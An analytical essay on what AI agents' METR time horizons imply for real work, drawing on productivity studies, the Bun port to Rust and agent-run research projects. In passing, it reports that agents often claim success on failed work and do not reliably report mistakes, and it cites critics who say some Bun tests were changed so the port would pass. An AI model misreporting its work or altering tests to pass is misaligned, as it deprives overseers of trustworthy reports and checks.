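The number of lines of code is a poor measure of output by itself, since AI can write ten lines where a person would write two. The drop from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is more informative. The release figure may still understate the gain to users, because a release can contain more improvements than before, and the researchers could not measure quality directly.

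They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort that turns it into a product. If code and human effort initially matter equally at one stage, doubling the code alone raises that stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

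Customers may be another bottleneck. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has grown in several of the four online stores studied, most sharply in Apple's and Google Chrome's. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The new products may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, so we can infer little about it from either explanation.

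### Weak agents or slow firms

Small gains can mean that agents do the work badly or that firms have not adapted to agents that do it well. In Epoch's test, the agents did the work badly. The writer didn't need approval from a committee or anyone else to use their results, but the results weren't good enough to use. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google, in which models reached 80% success only on tasks that take minutes, also measure failures on single tasks, not how a company is organized.

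At the company with the doubling target, developers did use the agents' work, but learning was part of what took time. Each developer's gain grew with experience of the tools. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) similarly traces the productivity gains of firms that invest in AI to organization capital, the lasting knowledge of how to produce things that a firm acquires through practice. A firm that buys an agent still has to acquire that knowledge, however long the agent's time horizon.

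But better models also appeared while those developers were gaining experience, and He and colleagues could not separate the effects of the three main releases. They also found that the gain was larger in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones, which could support either explanation. Old code tends to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, which would make it harder for an agent to work on. It may also serve more customers and need more approvals, which would delay a change regardless of its quality.

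Delay from review is also hard to classify as either organizational or technical. Review is part of a firm's procedure, but the firm needs it because agents make mistakes and don't reliably report them. If agents were more dependable, the firm could review less, which would remove some of the delay without any reorganization. The firm would still need time to agree on what to build and to persuade customers to try it.

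Researchers could separate the two causes by giving one team a newer model while keeping its procedures the same, and having another team reorganize while keeping its old model. Kim, Kim and Koning did the second when they taught founders about reorganization without giving them better tools. A trial that also included teams with both changes would test the prediction from chaining that a better model helps most where a firm has already stopped checking every step.

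## What a month-long horizon would and would not let an agent do

The longest horizon reported so far is about one work week, so nobody has yet observed an agent with a month-long horizon in a job. Predictions about what such an agent could do have to rely on METR's reasons for choosing a month, the shape of the fitted curve, and the few very long projects that agents have already attempted.

### Why METR chose a month

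Kwa and colleagues took one of their reasons from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In 2023 Ngo defined a "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month of working hours for the same task. Kwa and colleagues summarize him as arguing that such a system would necessarily beat people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries.

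A month-long horizon on METR's scale is a narrower achievement than one in Ngo's sense, because Ngo compares an AI with people on most kinds of task, whereas METR records how often an agent succeeds on software and research tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this difference but add that abilities in different areas have tended to rise together, so an agent with a month-long software horizon may be quite capable elsewhere. Abilities can still be very uneven. In a later note for METR, Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

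METR's scale is harder than it looks, because a person who has a month for a task doesn't automatically have a month-long horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of about an hour and a half for their own baseliners, although METR paid them for up to eight hours on each task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. Even so, an agent with a month-long horizon might beat most people on tasks of METR's kind.

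METR's other reason matters more for jobs. New employees begin to finish onboarding and produce something of value after about a month, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that an agent with a month-long horizon "could be capable of acquiring context like a human employee". It could then do high-context tasks as well as low-context ones. If they are right, the agent would spend its first weeks learning the organization, which would resolve the critics' main complaint.

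A measured horizon of 167 hours would not show this, because METR's tasks include no colleagues and no organization to learn about. An agent that succeeded on month-long versions of them would show that it can keep a long piece of work coherent when the instructions are complete. A new employee spends the first month finding out who knows what, which documents are out of date and what her manager worries about. Success at the agent's task is weak evidence of success at the employee's, even though both take a month. SWE-CoWork tested the second kind of skill in a small way, and Claude Opus 5.5 never went back for about a third of the answers that colleagues had put off.

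Onboarding also adds to the length of the work, so an agent that spends a month learning an organization before a month-long task has to complete two months of work. With a month-long horizon and a typical slope, its chance of success over the two months is about 36%. If onboarding takes six months, its chance over all seven is about 16%. A company could avoid repeating the onboarding if the agent kept what it had learned, but that requires continual learning, which a horizon doesn't measure.

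So the onboarding argument is best read as a conjecture. It is most plausible where onboarding is short and involves mostly reading, as it might on a well-documented software project.

### How much a manager would have to supply

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa warned that speculating about months-long or years-long horizons is "fraught". He explained that METR never defined very precisely which population of tasks its suite represents, so researchers who extended the suite in different but reasonable ways could find quite different trends. He also left open whether an AI with a three-year horizon would still need a manager's usual feedback, because METR's tasks can't show this.

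The same question arises for a month-long horizon, and a calculation shows how much the answer matters. Suppose a project consists of four 40-hour stages. A manager checks each stage, and the agent repeats any stage that fails. For the table, suppose also that each agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as is typical.

| | One-week horizon | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the whole project alone | 23% | About 50% |
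| Chance of completing one stage | 50% | 77% |
| Average number of attempts with a check after each stage | 8 | 5.2 |
| Average number of failures the manager must catch | 4 | 1.2 |

With a manager who catches every failure, both agents finish the project. Agents usually work faster than people, so both might finish within the month. On this reading, an agent with a one-week horizon can already do a month-long project, and the longer horizon mainly reduces the manager's work. Without a manager, the longer horizon roughly doubles the chance of success.

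Real projects are harder to divide into stages and check. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't be trivially split, and a bad decision in the first week may look fine until the fourth. The manager also has to tell failed stages from successful ones, which is hard when agents often report success on work that has failed. Still, some of the disagreement about long horizons probably arises because one side pictures the agent working alone and the other pictures it working under a competent manager.

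The argument against Kwa's caution is that time would limit an agent that is reliable over a month no more than it limits people. People carry out a three-year project by working for a few weeks, recording their progress, and revising the plan, rather than planning everything in detail at the start and working from memory. On this view, an agent that could do any month of such a project, including the revising, could continue through the third year.

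METR's reasoning partly supports this. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to complete every task an expert can, at a given success rate, would by definition have an infinite horizon at that rate. Horizons would therefore have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such a system appeared. Kwa considers this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply growth would depart from an exponential trend. In the timelines model of AI Futures, a forecasting group, changing the one parameter that controls this departure moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

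The contrary view depends heavily on the agent being reliable and on its horizon being measured on real work, so we can infer little from it about an agent that completes half of METR's month-long tasks. People also get through long projects by applying what they learned in earlier months, and an agent that can't do this may run into the same obstacle every month.

### What even odds at a month imply for shorter tasks

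METR's curve can be turned round to give the longest task an agent completes at any chosen success rate:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

As before, h is the 50% horizon, p the success rate and β the slope. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86. For a month-long horizon, the formula gives:

| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 167 hours |
| 80% | 33 hours |
| 90% | 13 hours |
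| 98% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 48 minutes |

An employer who accepts 80% reliability could give this agent most of a week's work at a time, but one who needs 99% could give it less than an hour's work. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only above 98% reliability, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

The figures at the bottom of the table are much less certain than those at the top. In the models that Kwa and colleagues measured, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. Across that range, the 80% figure for a month-long horizon runs from 28 to 42 hours, but the 99% figure runs from 26 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes.

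In a note for METR, Kwa gives further reasons to distrust the 99% figure. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves on the tasks it usually fails, the curve flattens, and the model's estimated 80% horizon can fall even though it got no worse at any task. The same distortion affects the 99% estimate.

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the 228 in METR's whole 1.1 suite. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would still fail only about three of those 300. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The 48-minute figure therefore comes from the formula rather than direct measurement, and isn't a sound basis for planning.

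### A port with a specification and research without one

Two projects from 2026 show how much the kind of work matters. In one, agents rewrote a million-line program in 11 days. In the other, agents spent six days on each of two research questions and produced papers that experts rejected.

The program was Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors before a program runs. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel and wrote over a million lines of code for roughly $165,000. Sumner estimated a human team would have needed about a year.

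The agents had an unusually complete specification, because the old program already did everything the new one had to do. OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*, a Russian report from May, describes a direct port that kept the architecture, the data structures and the external libraries. The agents also had Bun's test suite, which was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could check the Rust version just as it had checked the Zig one. They were supervised by Sumner, who could supply more context than most people. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes him as saying that for most of the 11 days he monitored the work, read outputs by hand and had Claude change the process when something went wrong.

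Doing a year of a team's work in 11 days does not mean an agent has a year-long horizon, because much of a port can be done file by file, and METR counts work that splits this way as many shorter tasks. Sixty-four copies running for 11 days also add up to nearly two years of running time.

The quality of the port is disputed. OpenNET reports that it passed the existing tests on every platform and ran at least as fast as the old version. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* say some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting faults the Zig version didn't have. Sumner says Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his copy.

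The public release took much longer than writing the code. The agents worked from 3 to 14 May, but *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) points out that no stable version had followed by 27 July. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists promised dates that slipped into mid-August, by which time the project had over 5,000 proposed changes waiting. Both are critical blog posts by developers. On the other side, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

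In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

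The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, discarded them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no solution of that kind existed, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. AI reviewers told the agents repeatedly that the papers weren't good enough, and often named the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

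| | Port of Bun | Research projects |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The existing program | A question, with no hint of a promising approach |
| Tests | A large existing suite | None, only advice from AI reviewers |
| Supervision | The program's creator, on most days | A software repair, a 24-hour extension and a request for clearer writing |
| Model cost | About $165,000 | At most $3,000 each |
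| Result | In use inside Anthropic, with the stable release delayed | Rejected by the original authors |

The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The models were different, and the port cost at least 55 times as much as either research project, although the research agents didn't spend their full budgets. An earlier agent from the same research group is a better comparison. It had a similar setup and an older model, and it built and released an iPhone app on its own. This suggests that the kind of work, rather than the setup, explains the difference in results.

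Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two papers, that the graders knew an AI had written them, and that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, except that this agent used up its budget in just over two days. Newer models have since appeared, but in their November update METR's researchers also found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

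A month-long horizon could still be useful for research, despite the rejections. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months. An agent with a 16-hour horizon, about the most METR's 1.1 suite can measure, would have only a 12% chance of completing a month-long task, so the curve would predict two failures out of two. The logs show that the agents failed at choosing what to try and when to start again, but succeeded at the engineering, which is what METR's tasks mostly reward. A longer horizon on those tasks would therefore be good evidence that agents could handle more projects like the port, but much weaker evidence that they could do the research.

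### How long tasks in ordinary jobs take

Few tasks in ordinary jobs last close to a month. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 12,000 examples of tasks from a US government list of what each occupation does. They kept tasks on which a language model could plausibly save at least a tenth of the time. People with experience of the work estimated how long each task takes, and most estimates were between one and ten hours. About 99% of the tasks took five days or less.

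The same people judged answers from 41 models, in more than 60,000 evaluations. They rated whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

| Kind of job | Average task length | Answers usable without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 hours | 55% |
| Computing and mathematics | 20.2 hours | 56% |
| Management | 16.8 hours | 56% |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 50% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 64% |
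| Healthcare support | 1.3 hours | 68% |

Task length had little effect on how well the models did. A task ten times as long was only about 7 percentage points less likely to get an answer usable without edits. The models also did worse on legal tasks than on computing tasks, even though the legal tasks were half as long on average. A month-long horizon would be far more than most jobs require if length were the only obstacle, but these results suggest that other obstacles matter too.

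When the curve is this flat, a long horizon does not imply reliability on short tasks. The line that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all 41 models crosses 50% at about 100 hours, which would give models from 2025 and earlier a horizon of more than half a month. But according to the same line, they would fail more than a third of one-hour tasks. The next table compares two imaginary agents with month-long horizons, one with a slope typical of METR's results and one with the slope from the workers' ratings.

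| Task length | Success with METR's slope | Success with the slope from workers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 93% | 59% |
| 40 hours | 77% | 54% |
| 167 hours | 50% | 50% |

An employer would find the first agent very useful and the second frustrating. Anyone told that an agent has a month-long horizon in a new field therefore also needs to know how often it succeeds at tasks that take a person an afternoon.

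Mertens and colleagues found a much flatter curve than METR did. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten it, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the more likely reason is that METR's tasks have fairly definite answers and theirs often don't. Software may not always follow METR's pattern either. Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs. Price ought to track hours of work, and he still doesn't know why there was no link.

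The ratings probably overstate how well the models do long tasks. Each model had to answer in 700 words or fewer, which seems too short to deliver a week of engineering. Every prompt also contained all the relevant information, so the study left out work that depends on opening files or talking to people repeatedly. Even so, 40% of the models' answers needed edits or more substantial rework, which fits SWE-CoWork's finding that most failures remain even when the requirements are complete.

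Newer models outperformed older ones by a similar amount on tasks of every length. If that trend continued, the best models would give answers usable without edits on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this projection as the fast end of what to expect. On work like this, models would improve by failing less often on tasks of every length, so a time horizon would be a poor measure of their progress.

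### One engineer's month

The following month of work, including the hours, is invented. An engineer looks after an online shop's payment system. The agent has a month-long horizon with METR's typical slope.

| Work | Her hours | What the horizon says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Move a library to another language, using the old code and tests | 30 | Covered |
| Make a nightly report finish in under ten minutes | 14 | Covered |
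| Fix six bugs, each with a test that fails | 12 | Covered |
| Add refunds in a second currency, under rules that finance and customer support know | 32 | Covered if someone supplies the context |
| Review colleagues' code by the team's standards | 15 | Covered if someone supplies the context |
| Trace an occasional fault that a colleague has seen before | 11 | Covered if someone supplies the context |
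| Train a new engineer | 17 | Nothing |
| Agree with the sales team which promised feature to postpone | 14 | Nothing |
| Persuade the warehouse team to change the data it sends | 12 | Nothing |
| Be on call, and answer for any decision to stop taking payments | 10 | Nothing |

No single item comes close to 167 hours, so the long horizon helps only because an agent that has one is more likely to succeed at shorter tasks. It would have about an 81% chance of moving the library, an 89% chance of completing the report and a 98% chance of fixing each two-hour bug. If these chances are independent, it would complete all eight covered tasks in about 64% of such months. In the other months, the engineer would have to find out which tasks had gone wrong.

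Her hours are the wrong measure for work that needs context unless somebody briefs the agent. Suppose a newcomer would take five times as long as she does to trace the fault, or 55 hours. The agent's chance of tracing it would then be about 72%. If a colleague's account of the earlier fault helped the agent as much as it helps her, that chance would rise to 91%. The refunds are a longer task, and a newcomer would probably be slowed by a smaller factor there, perhaps taking twice as long, but would eventually talk to finance. An agent that never did so could write clean code, pass every test it thought of, and still refund customers at the wrong exchange rate.

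The agent may also be able to do the work in the remaining 53 hours. It might explain the code to the new engineer very well, or draft the message to the warehouse team. But METR's tasks include nothing similar, so a horizon of a month, or even a year, is no evidence of whether it can. Decisions made in these hours can also change the other tasks in the table. If the engineer and the sales team decide to postpone refunds in a second currency, the month no longer includes the largest task that needed context, and the agent's chance of completing it no longer matters.
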